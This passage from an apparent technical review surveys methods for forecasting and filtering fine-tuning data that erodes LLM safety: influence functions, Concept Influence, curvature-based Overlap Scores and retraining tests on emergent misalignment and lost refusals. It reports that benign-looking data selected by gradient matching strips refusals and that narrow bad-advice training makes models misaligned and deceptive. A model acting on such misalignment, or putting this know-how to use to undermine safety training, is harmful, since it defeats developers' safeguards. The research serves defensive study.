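| LiSSA, an iterative approximation | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf, an approximation for LoRA | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of internal activations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

At 8%, random choice would also be right 8% of the time. Two of the methods did far worse, which suggests they were systematically biased toward harmless examples, not just noisy. On Mistral-7B, they fell from 82.5% to 21.2%, while activation similarity stayed at 96% or above.

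Li and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that fine-tuning may not have converged. Another is that with LoRA the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in relatively few directions, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity and adds almost nothing. The similar results with and without the Hessian fit this second explanation. But low rank alone doesn't make the correction negligible. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the training examples' gradients lie entirely within the curved directions, so the damping must also be large compared with the curvature there.

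Their third explanation is that changes in weights need not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data each moved Llama-2's weights by a distance of 0.13, but the attack success rate changed by 0.24 points in the first case and 90.71 in the second. This is strong evidence against using distance to measure risk. It is weak evidence about forecasts based on an inner product with the safety gradient, because two weight changes of equal length can point in very different directions.

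The identification test also assumes that the examples with harmful labels matter most. That is plausible when 20 explicit examples raise the attack success rate from almost 0% to 90%, but only retraining without the selected examples could confirm it.

### Retraining without a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI ran such a retraining test on emergent misalignment in 2026. Reddy and colleagues recount that in the first experiments on this effect, models trained on insecure code gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose. These controls distinguish emergent misalignment from the general weakening of refusals that any fine-tuning can cause.

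Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one pass on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were then misaligned, compared with under 5% before. They scored every training example by its estimated influence on this behavior, removed a fifth of the data and trained again from the original model. They did 12 training runs for each way of choosing which data to remove, one for each combination of four random initializations and three data orderings.

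| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | about 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that rates the safety of requests and answers from their text. It labeled all the bad advice unsafe, so the researchers used its probabilities to rank the examples instead. Averaging over 12 runs was important because the fall from 45% to 40% is no larger than the typical difference between random seeds that Cao and colleagues found in their benign fine-tuning runs. The effect also appeared with bad automotive and educational advice. The scores also distinguished examples between the extremes. When the researchers trained on successive tenths of the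 data, from the most to the least influential, misalignment generally fell, though not at every step.

The score partly reflects how well an example teaches the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice in the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%. The printed examples fit this, since one of the most influential tells an aspiring marketer to avoid all courses and post at random, while one of the least influential only recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience.

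EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity between gradients, which involves no curvature correction. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, in which the Hessian, the part of the calculation that takes the most computation, also contributed little. The two studies differ on whether the gradients themselves are informative, which may be because they tested them differently. Li and colleagues took the gradient of a single harmful answer, which also reflects the answer's wording and format. Paulo and colleagues contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same question, which largely canceled the features common to both. He and colleagues needed a safe reference for the same reason.

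The studies also measured success differently. In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal parts good and bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked most influential left the retrained models slightly less misaligned than removing the fifth selected using WildGuard. A method can therefore be worse at recognizing harmful examples but better at finding those whose removal reduces misalignment. Li and colleagues' test can't detect this difference because it is based on labels.

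The scores transferred poorly between models. Two runs of the same model with different seeds ranked the examples similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Across models, the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for automotive advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When the researchers filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, it generally mattered less which fifth of the data they removed than with OLMo's own scores. Scoring the data once with a convenient model and reusing the scores for others would therefore lose part of the benefit.

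The main limitation for a forecaster is that these results are retrospective. The scores came from the misaligned model's own answers and weights, so they could be computed only after the fine-tuning whose effect a forecaster would want to predict. The method did not require every test question, since using only half of the 44 questions to compute the scores made little difference.

### Influence on a concept

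In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) also wanted to avoid scores that depend on the wording of one answer, so they replaced the answer with a concept vector v, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. The measured behavior is then v·a(x), where a(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for input x. The rest of the influence formula, including the EK-FAC approximation, stays the same.

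Researchers tested Concept Influence by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned: strange opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and mathematics solutions with mistakes. They then filtered the data, retrained the models and had a judge score the trait from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, filtering with Concept Influence changed the trait more reliably than filtering with ordinary influence functions. Harmless data can hide much of the effect of harmful data. In the insecure-code run, training Qwen on the full mixture gave an "evil" score near 1, but training it on the most influential subset gave a score about ten times as high.

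Two other scores take less compute because they don't use gradients. Projection difference measures how much further along v the training answer lies than the answer the model would have written itself. Vector filter uses only the activation of the training answer. Kowal and colleagues derive both from Concept Influence by replacing first the Hessian and then the link between weights and activations with identity matrices. These are drastic simplifications, so retraining results are better evidence for the two scores than the derivation is.

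| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include approximating the inverse Hessian. The scores that take little compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. On mathematics data with mistakes, vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the gradient-based methods were more reliable.

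Unlike the EleutherAI scores, the two low-compute scores need only the original model, so they can be computed before fine-tuning. The researchers tried them on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations with a small share of toxic content. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a measure of its conversational ability from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that vector filter rated safest produced the same ability with an "evil" score of 0.8. This is a weaker test than the ones on deliberately misaligned datasets, because the two "evil" scores differ by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

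### Differentiating through the whole run

One can also differentiate the actual training run instead of assuming convergence. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the final measurement as a function of the weight given to each training example. If the initial parameters, data order and every other source of randomness are fixed, the example weights determine the measurement. The gradient of this function is the exact influence function for that run.

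The calculation works backward through training, starting with the gradient of the final measurement with respect to the final model. At each earlier step, it computes how the examples in that batch affected the measurement through that update, then carries the gradient back to the previous weights and optimizer averages. An example's total influence is the sum of its contributions from all steps. The method accounts for Adam's momentum and rescaling because it differentiates the actual update rule.

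In the one-weight example, this reduces to a short formula. Let g be the example's gradient, S′ the slope of the safety measure and T the number of steps on the full dataset. The effect of extra weight ε is

−ηεgS′ × [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + … + (1 − ηh)ᵀ⁻¹]

When T = 1, only the first term remains, which is the first-order forecast for an example with weight ε. As T grows, the sum in brackets approaches 1/(ηh) and the result approaches −εgS′/h, the classical influence function. The 25-step values in the earlier table lie between these two.

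Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, with LoRA on three instruction datasets. They removed random subsets of 1% of the data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test questions. MAGIC's average Spearman correlation was 0.97, while existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, whereas EK-FAC's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

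EK-FAC's failure here is compatible with its success in the bad-advice experiment. Removing a random 1% of examples changes the loss only slightly, and the effects of individual examples largely cancel. Removing the top-ranked fifth combines many effects in the same direction, so even a noisy ranking can help.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of training examples removed rose toward 20%, because its formula is still a linear approximation in the example weights. Safety filters often remove about that much, and they choose examples with large effects, which probably makes the linear approximation less accurate. Predicting the total damage from a dataset would require extrapolating to the removal of every example in it.

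MAGIC needs a completed training run, so it can't warn a company before training starts. It can predict how the result would have changed with different data, which might save some of the repeated fine-tuning rounds that GradShield requires. The prediction applies to that particular run, so *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies the method to a model as it acquires new capabilities, checks its predictions by retraining from a stored optimizer state with the same data order. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes to the example weights change the gradient only slightly. Many standard setups fail this condition and need adjusting. The final measurement must be differentiable, so a safety application would still need a proxy for judged answers.

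Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. One backward pass is enough for a single number, such as the average log-probability of refusal over all test prompts, but predicting which individual refusals will disappear takes a separate pass for every prompt.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by combining measurements. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can give the influence on any weighted sum of measurements from different prompts. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of these sums and estimates the individual influences from them, with an additional forward calculation for each pass. It was tested on a 92-million-parameter model with 500 test queries, again by removing 1% of the fine-tuning data. Exact MAGIC needed 500 passes and reached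 an average Spearman correlation of 0.995, while SPELL reached 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. For forecasts of individual answers, using 80% fewer passes lowered the correlation by almost half.

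## Curvature-based forecasts

Influence functions use the curvature of the training loss to estimate where the weights will end up. Curvature can also enter a forecast through the safety measure itself. The quadratic forecast adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to the first-order forecast:

S(θ + Δθ) − S(θ) ≈ ∇S(θ)·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here H is the Hessian of the safety measure, not of the training loss. For a small update, the second term is usually a minor correction. But with one common safety measure, the gradient is zero, so only the second term remains.

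### When the safety gradient is zero

Suppose a developer treats the aligned model, with weights θ*, as the standard of good behavior and measures damage by how far a changed model's answers depart from it. A natural measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats:

D(θ) = E[log p(y | x; θ*) − log p(y | x; θ)]

The expectation E is an average over harmful prompts x and over answers y sampled from the aligned model. D is zero at θ* and never negative, so θ* is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. The first-order forecast is therefore zero for every update, and the leading term is

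D(θ* + Δθ) ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ, where g = ∇log p(y | x; θ*) is the gradient of one answer's log-probability, so ΔθᵀFΔθ is the average of (g·Δθ)². Each g·Δθ is the first-order forecast of the change in one answer's log-probability, and the Fisher forecast is half the average of the squares of these forecasts. A forecaster can compute it from a sample of gradients without building the matrix. However, squaring removes the signs, so it cannot be used to predict that an update will make the model safer.

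In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) base a theory of safety damage on this formula. They define safety as the average log-probability of ideal answers and assume the aligned model already gives those answers with exactly the ideal probabilities. Any loss of safety then equals the KL divergence.

Real chat models don't meet this assumption. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before any further training, so some updates could make it safer, and the forecast has to include the first-order term again. Springer and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, that the loss of safety is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ in every direction, up to a cubic error. But this assumption also requires the gradient to be zero, because otherwise a small enough step along the gradient would improve safety and violate the bound.

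### Hessian, Fisher matrix and empirical Fisher matrix

The literature uses three matrices to describe curvature. The Hessian depends on the quantity the forecaster chooses, and its curvature can be positive or negative. The Fisher matrix averages ggᵀ over answers the model generates, so it depends only on the model and the prompts, and its curvature is never negative. It equals the Hessian of the KL divergence at θ*. The empirical Fisher matrix averages ggᵀ over answers chosen in advance, such as written refusals.

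A model with one weight w shows how much the Fisher and empirical Fisher values can differ. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The Fisher value is p(1 − p), which in this model is also the slope of p with respect to w. The empirical Fisher value for refusals is (1 − p)².

| Refusal probability | Hessian of the refusal probability | Fisher | Empirical Fisher for refusals |
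|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | −0.072 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | −0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

At a refusal probability of 0.9, lowering the weight by 0.1 reduces the probability by about 0.009, and raising it by 0.1 increases the probability by about the same amount. The first-order forecast of refusal probability closely matches both changes. The Fisher forecast is 0.00045 nats in both cases.

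The empirical Fisher value also shrinks as the model learns the chosen answers. As the refusal probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the empirical Fisher value falls by a factor of 100 and the Fisher value by a factor of 9. A drop in the empirical Fisher can therefore reflect nothing more than a better fit to the written refusals. The number of examples also limits how many directions can have nonzero curvature. With one gradient for each of 100 answers, the empirical Fisher matrix can have at most 100 such directions, however many weights the model has.

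### Sensitive directions and random ones

The Fisher forecast depends on both the length and the direction of an update. If the weights move 0.01 along a direction with curvature 1,000, the predicted KL divergence is ½ × 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.05 nats. In a model that can only refuse or comply, this could mean that the refusal probability falls from 90% to about 78% or rises to about 97%, because the divergence measures only how much the answers change.

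Now suppose a model has a billion weights, with this curvature in only 100 directions and none in the others. On average, a random displacement of the same length has one ten-millionth (100 divided by a billion) of its squared length in those 100 directions. The predicted increase falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Even a first AdamW step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which has a length of about 0.3, would produce an increase of only about 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats if its direction were random.

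Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and use it as a null model, a prediction of what would happen if benign fine-tuning moved the weights in random directions. Because benign fine-tuning often does serious damage, they conclude that its updates can't be random with respect to safety. That conclusion is sound if only a few directions are sensitive, but it doesn't explain how the updates come to overlap with them.

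### Testing the Overlap Score

To see whether this overlap predicts damage, Springer and colleagues developed the Overlap Score. They calculate it as follows:

1. For each weight matrix, compute the gradients for 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.
2. Use a fixed random matrix to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and form an empirical Fisher matrix F from the results.
3. Fine-tune the model, subtract the old weights from the new ones and compress this difference with the same random matrix to get a vector v.
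4. Compute vᵀFv for each weight matrix and average the results within each transformer block.

This is the Fisher forecast for the whole run, apart from the compression error and the missing factor of ½. It averages the squared first-order forecasts for the log-probabilities of the 100 completions.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B chat models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

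| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 high-risk Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
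| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the runs on bad advice and explicitly harmful answers had much higher Overlap Scores than those on the benign datasets. The high-risk Alpaca set, which He and colleagues had selected by gradient matching on Llama-2-7B-Chat, did almost as much damage as the bad advice, but its Overlap Score did not clearly separate it from the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that compression noise or the variety of topics in Alpaca may be responsible.

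This exception is only one miss in seven, but it matters because the high-risk Alpaca examples are the only damaging set that looks harmless. A person or a classifier reading the data could recognize the financial and medical advice as harmful, so a score based on weights could add the most on the Alpaca examples. GSM8K is another difficult case. The paper groups it with the benign datasets that have low scores, yet fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness rating to 3.42, close to the 3.68 for the high-risk Alpaca set.

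The score also grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so part of the separation could come from how far each run moved them. Comparing the score with squared distance alone would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

With LoRA, the Overlap Score did not clearly track the harmfulness ratings. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix a poorer guide. They also suggest that LoRA's restricted updates make the curvature of the fine-tuning loss more important.

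### Whether the score is prospective

Springer and colleagues calculate the overlap using the weight change from the finished run, although they describe it as "quantifiable before observing safety failures" and say that it requires only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. A developer can therefore compute it before testing the model's answers, but not before training. This could save the work of generating and judging 520 answers, a much smaller benefit than avoiding a harmful run.

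A forecaster could use the same formula to predict the effect of a single step by computing the Fisher matrix at the current weights and inserting the optimizer's next update. For a whole run, they would need to predict the final weight change or get it from a trial run. The experiments test neither approach, so they show that overlap can help explain damage in full fine-tuning, but not that it can forecast damage from a dataset.

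### Why first-order forecasts can still work

Springer and colleagues argue that first-order methods can't detect the way fine-tuning erodes safety, whereas in ASCENT, first-order forecasts closely matched changes in judged safety. The two results are compatible because they concern different safety measures, directions and time spans.

ASCENT, by Qi and colleagues, uses a judged score. An update can raise or lower the score of a model that sometimes complies, so the gradient need not be zero. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the aligned model by definition, regardless of how the model refuses. The gradient of a judged score can also be zero if the model already receives the highest possible score on every prompt, because no update can then improve it.

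The tests of ASCENT also used weight changes built from the safety gradient, whereas Springer and colleagues study updates that start out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. For those updates, curvature can easily outweigh the first-order effect.

The difference in time span is easy to miss because "first-order" refers to two separate approximations. A first-order forecast treats safety as a linear function of the weights. Springer and colleagues mainly criticize a different approximation, which treats the path of the weights during training as a straight line. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H_ft its Hessian at the start, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by

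θ(t) − θ* ≈ −tg + ½t²H_ft g

The second term can bend the path toward sensitive directions even if g is perpendicular to them. The prediction that damage initially grows with the fourth power of training time depends on this bending. A forecast for one known optimizer step doesn't need to model the bending, because the forecaster starts from the actual Δθ and doesn't have to predict the path.

### How fine-tuning changes the curvature of refusals

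Guo and colleagues examined how fine-tuning changes sensitivity itself, rather than how far an update moves along sensitive directions. They computed a separate empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in Llama-3.1-8B. For safety, they used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset paired with correct answers.

The curvature was more concentrated for safety than for SciQ. On average, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for SciQ. In layer 30, the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. The gap was smaller by another measure, which found about 8 important directions for safety and 11 for SciQ.

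They then trained the model on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, which reduced its attack success rate on their benchmark to 0%. The largest safety eigenvalues fell by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples then raised the attack success rate to 59.6%, although a quadratic forecast from the refusal-trained model would have predicted that small weight changes were now much less dangerous.

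Computing the empirical Fisher on written refusals may explain part of this mismatch. The 100 safety examples came from the same set the researchers had used to train the model to refuse. That training makes the refusals more probable and their gradients smaller, so the empirical Fisher would shrink even if the model's actual sensitivity fell much less. A 25-step run may also move the weights too far for curvature at the starting point to be informative.

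After the Alpaca training, safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose sharply near the output. In the last layer, the largest eigenvalue for the down-projection matrix, which writes the multilayer perceptron's output to the main stream of activations, increased 11.2-fold. In a parallel experiment with a model trained on SciQ, the corresponding increase was 1.2-fold, and SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. The written refusals probably became less likely after the Alpaca training, which would enlarge their gradients, but this alone wouldn't explain why the increase was limited to the late layers.

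Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. Recovery experiments support this. Training on 10 safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights.

They also copied internal activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the activations after the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the model favored refusal tokens over compliance tokens. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a normalization and the output matrix come after that layer. Copying its activations reproduces almost everything that determines the next token, so it should have a large effect wherever in the network the damage began.

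Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, seem to find that fine-tuning changes curvature very little on harmful content. They moved the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct in two directions and mapped the loss on 32 examples over a 20 by 20 grid, before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general instructions.

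However, their measure is based on the correlation between the two curvature maps, so it doesn't detect changes in scale. If the curvature became 11 times larger at every point, the measured difference would still be zero. Their two directions could also miss a change along the most sensitive direction in one late layer. In both studies, much of the safety behavior survives fine-tuning, and later training can restore it. Bach and colleagues use curvature to choose weight changes that restore refusals with little loss of performance on the new task, not to forecast damage.

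### A quadratic forecast of forgetting

The quadratic forecast has had a direct test against measured changes, but for general forgetting instead of safety. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with 60 million parameters on StarCoder, a dataset of computer code. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on its original pretraining text. Long pretraining makes the gradient of that loss small, so they left out the first-order term and predicted the rise as

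½ΔθᵀHΔθ = ½‖Δθ‖²κ

where H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss and κ is the curvature along the direction of the weight change. The researchers used the actual weight change from each finished run, so this was a retrospective test of the approximation.

The forecast usually overestimated forgetting. It was close to the measured loss at low fine-tuning learning rates, but the overestimate grew with the learning rate and with the amount of pretraining, which ranged from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. A loss that rises steeply near the starting weights and then levels off would produce this pattern. In these experiments, the forecast was more useful as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as an estimate of it.

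The paper also gives evidence that curvature affects forgetting and isn't just correlated with it. The researchers pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes raise the loss only a little. After 192 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning to the same loss on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. The SAM models had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, and Watts and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to this rather than to smaller weight changes.

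Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained Llama model with ASAM, an adaptive version of SAM. With 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 42.1%, compared with 59.6% for ordinary full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 49.4% and 67.6%. The runs used different batch sizes, so curvature may not explain the whole difference.

These results don't show how well a quadratic forecast would predict lost refusals, which can depend on far fewer tokens than the average pretraining loss does. A formula that overestimates forgetting may not overestimate damage to safety.

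### Examples that share a batch

Curvature also changes how much of a forecast one can attribute to each training example. A first-order forecast for plain gradient descent is the sum of the examples' separate effects. The quadratic term multiplies the whole update by itself, so it includes interactions between every pair of examples in the batch.

Suppose two examples each move the weights by the same amount in the same sensitive direction. Together, they move the weights twice as far, so the Fisher forecast of the damage is four times as large as for either alone. If they move the weights in opposite directions, the forecast is zero. A filter that scores each example separately would miss both effects.

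Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, worked out how to divide these interactions among the examples. This paper introduced In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Ding and colleagues later adapted for Adam. For an update −ηΣg_j, where g_j is the gradient of example j and the sum runs over the batch, the share of the change in validation loss that belongs to example z is

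−η∇ℓ_val·g_z + (η²/2) g_zᵀH_val Σg_j

The first term is the first-order effect. The second is a gradient-Hessian-gradient product, where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. This term measures how the movement caused by the example combines with the movement caused by the whole batch.

The formula assigns less credit to examples that duplicate one another. For a weight with a validation gradient of 1, a curvature of 10 and a learning rate of 0.02, a single example with a gradient of 1 changes the validation loss by −0.018, which is a first-order effect of −0.02 plus a curvature correction of 0.002. Adding an identical example to the batch doubles the correction for each, so each example's share is −0.016. The total is −0.032, which is less than twice the effect of one example alone.

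The researchers need only one extra backward pass to calculate the product for every example in a batch, because the Hessian multiplies the same summed gradient each time. Training took about twice as long as normal with the second-order method and almost no extra time with the first-order method. A similar Hessian product could measure how strongly the fine-tuning loss bends the weights' path toward sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues didn't test that part of their theory because they thought it would take too much computation.

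Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy of the approximations on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. They took plain gradient steps on random subsets of a batch and compared the predicted and actual changes in validation loss.

| Learning rate | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | generally below 5% | generally below 2% |
| 0.0001 | below 10% | below 4% |

The curvature term cut the error by roughly half or more. Relative error was higher at the lower learning rate, although theory predicts the reverse. The researchers attribute this to numerical error and to dividing by very small changes in loss. They removed the most extreme 20% of cases, where a change close to zero could inflate the relative error.

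The better, second-order approximation made almost no difference to how the scores ranked training data. In one test, GPT-4 wrote new passages on topics similar to those of known training passages, and the scores ranked each original passage among about 320,000 others. The original's average rank was 145.6 with the first-order method and 141.6 with the second-order method. In another test, removing all training data with negative scores let the retrained model reach the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps with either method.

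For ordinary validation loss, the extra backward pass therefore improved the predicted size of the change but hardly justified the added computation for choosing data. The pass could be more useful for a safety measure with a gradient close to zero, because the first-order scores would then contain little information. Wang and colleagues did not test that case, and their formula assumes plain gradient descent, although they trained GPT-2 with AdamW.

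## Where the approximation fails within one step

First-order and quadratic forecasts both extrapolate from derivatives at the starting weights. The extrapolation can fail when the update changes the model's logits, when the softmax function turns those logits into probabilities, when the model picks the tokens of an answer, or when a judge rates that answer. Rounding can also alter the update before the model uses it. Researchers have measured some of these failures in large language models, but the evidence for others is a calculation or a test on small networks.

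### Why very wide networks are almost linear

The linear regime is the range of weight changes over which a model's outputs change almost linearly with its weights. In a very wide network this range is large, because a useful change in the output needs only a tiny change in each weight. Suppose a model has n pairs of weights aᵢ and bᵢ, all equal to 1 or −1, and its output is

f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢ

Changing the weights by c times the gradient of f changes the output by exactly 2c + c²f/n. The first-order forecast is 2c, and its error is c²f/n. If the signs are random, f is typically about 1 in size, so with n = 10,000 pairs and c = 1, the forecast is 2 and the error is only about 0.0001.

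The neural tangent kernel (NTK) extends this idea to whole training runs. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), where θ₀ are the starting weights. A large value means that a gradient step on x′ strongly affects the output for x. If the network is infinitely wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights, the kernel stays constant under gradient descent, so one can calculate the result of training without running it.

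Unlike the networks in the theory, pretrained language models have finite width. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights and often uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent. In the example above, pretraining might have given both weights in every pair the same sign. The output f would then be 100 and the error 0.01, a hundred times larger than with random signs. That error is still small, but the theory for random weights doesn't guarantee a small error in a real network.

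### What fine-tuning experiments found

Malladi and colleagues define kernel behavior by two properties. Linearization means that each step changes the output by approximately the gradient times the weight change. Fixed features means that the gradient stays close to its value before training. A one-step forecast needs only linearization, because the forecaster can recompute the gradient before every step. A run can lack fixed features, and so depart from kernel theory, even if each step is nearly linear.

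Tests of the theory on 14 language tasks used models that fill in missing words, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with the predictions of a kernel computed at the pretrained weights. The kernel performed well only when a prompt turned the task into a fill-in-the-blank question, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" after a film review. In those cases it could often describe the course of fine-tuning too. The version for Adam replaces one of the kernel's two gradients with its sign, which matches Adam's behavior early in training.

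Their explanation is that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model has little left to learn. If a model already gives the desired token a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is only −0.01. At a probability of 0.01, it is −0.99. By this reasoning, fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instructions it already answers well should stay closer to the linear regime than fine-tuning it on harmful answers it would almost never give. The 14 tasks did not include refusals, so this remains a conjecture.

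*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites this work as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is close to linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) read the same results more cautiously, noting that linearization does not always appear. They tried to enforce it by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss to keep the weights near their starting point. For squared loss and gradient descent, they proved a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and a linearized version of it, but this bound grows in proportion to training time even with a strong penalty.

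They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and AdamW. The table shows how far the weights moved and how much the outputs differed from those of the linearized model. CoLA tests grammatical judgment, and SST-2 tests sentiment classification.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: output gap | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
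| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 3.40 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 2.52 | 2.79 |

Penalizing distance from the starting weights usually narrowed the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version, with little loss of accuracy for penalties up to 10. But the gap stayed large. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cut the distance by 71% but the gap by only 28%. If the gap came only from curvature along a fixed direction, it would have shrunk by about 91%, because it would grow with the square of the distance. The linearized model follows its own training path, so part of the gap may come from the two models ending at different weights. On SST-2, the run without a penalty moved farthest but had a smaller gap than the run with a penalty of 0.1, so distance alone is a poor guide to linearity. These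 results come from whole training runs of a small model, so they are only indirect evidence about a single step in a chat model.

Chang and colleagues made the most direct measurement in a larger language model. In their logit test on Qwen3-4B, forecasts were accurate for short movements but failed at a distance of 0.1.

### Whether larger models are easier to forecast

The theory of wide networks suggests that larger models are more linear, and one set of experiments on image models supports this. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) compares versions of CLIP, a family of models that link images and text, that were fine-tuned normally, fine-tuned in linearized form, or linearized after normal fine-tuning. Normal fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The comparison uses accuracy on image tasks after whole fine-tuning runs, which can stay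 the same even if individual outputs differ.

A larger model may have a wider linear regime, but the choice of learning rate can cancel this advantage. Chen and colleagues' study of learning rates for post-training describes a common rule that adjusts the rate so that each update changes a model's internal features by about the same amount at every size. Developers may also take steps that use more of the wider regime. The same researchers' first-order forecasts for DPO in 32-bit precision became less accurate as they trained more blocks of one model, but that experiment varied the number of trainable weights, not the size of the model.

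Qi, Wang and colleagues pooled the results of their two models, so we can't tell from their data whether safety was easier to forecast in the larger one. Even separate results would not be enough to isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different families.

### How far a Taylor series can reach

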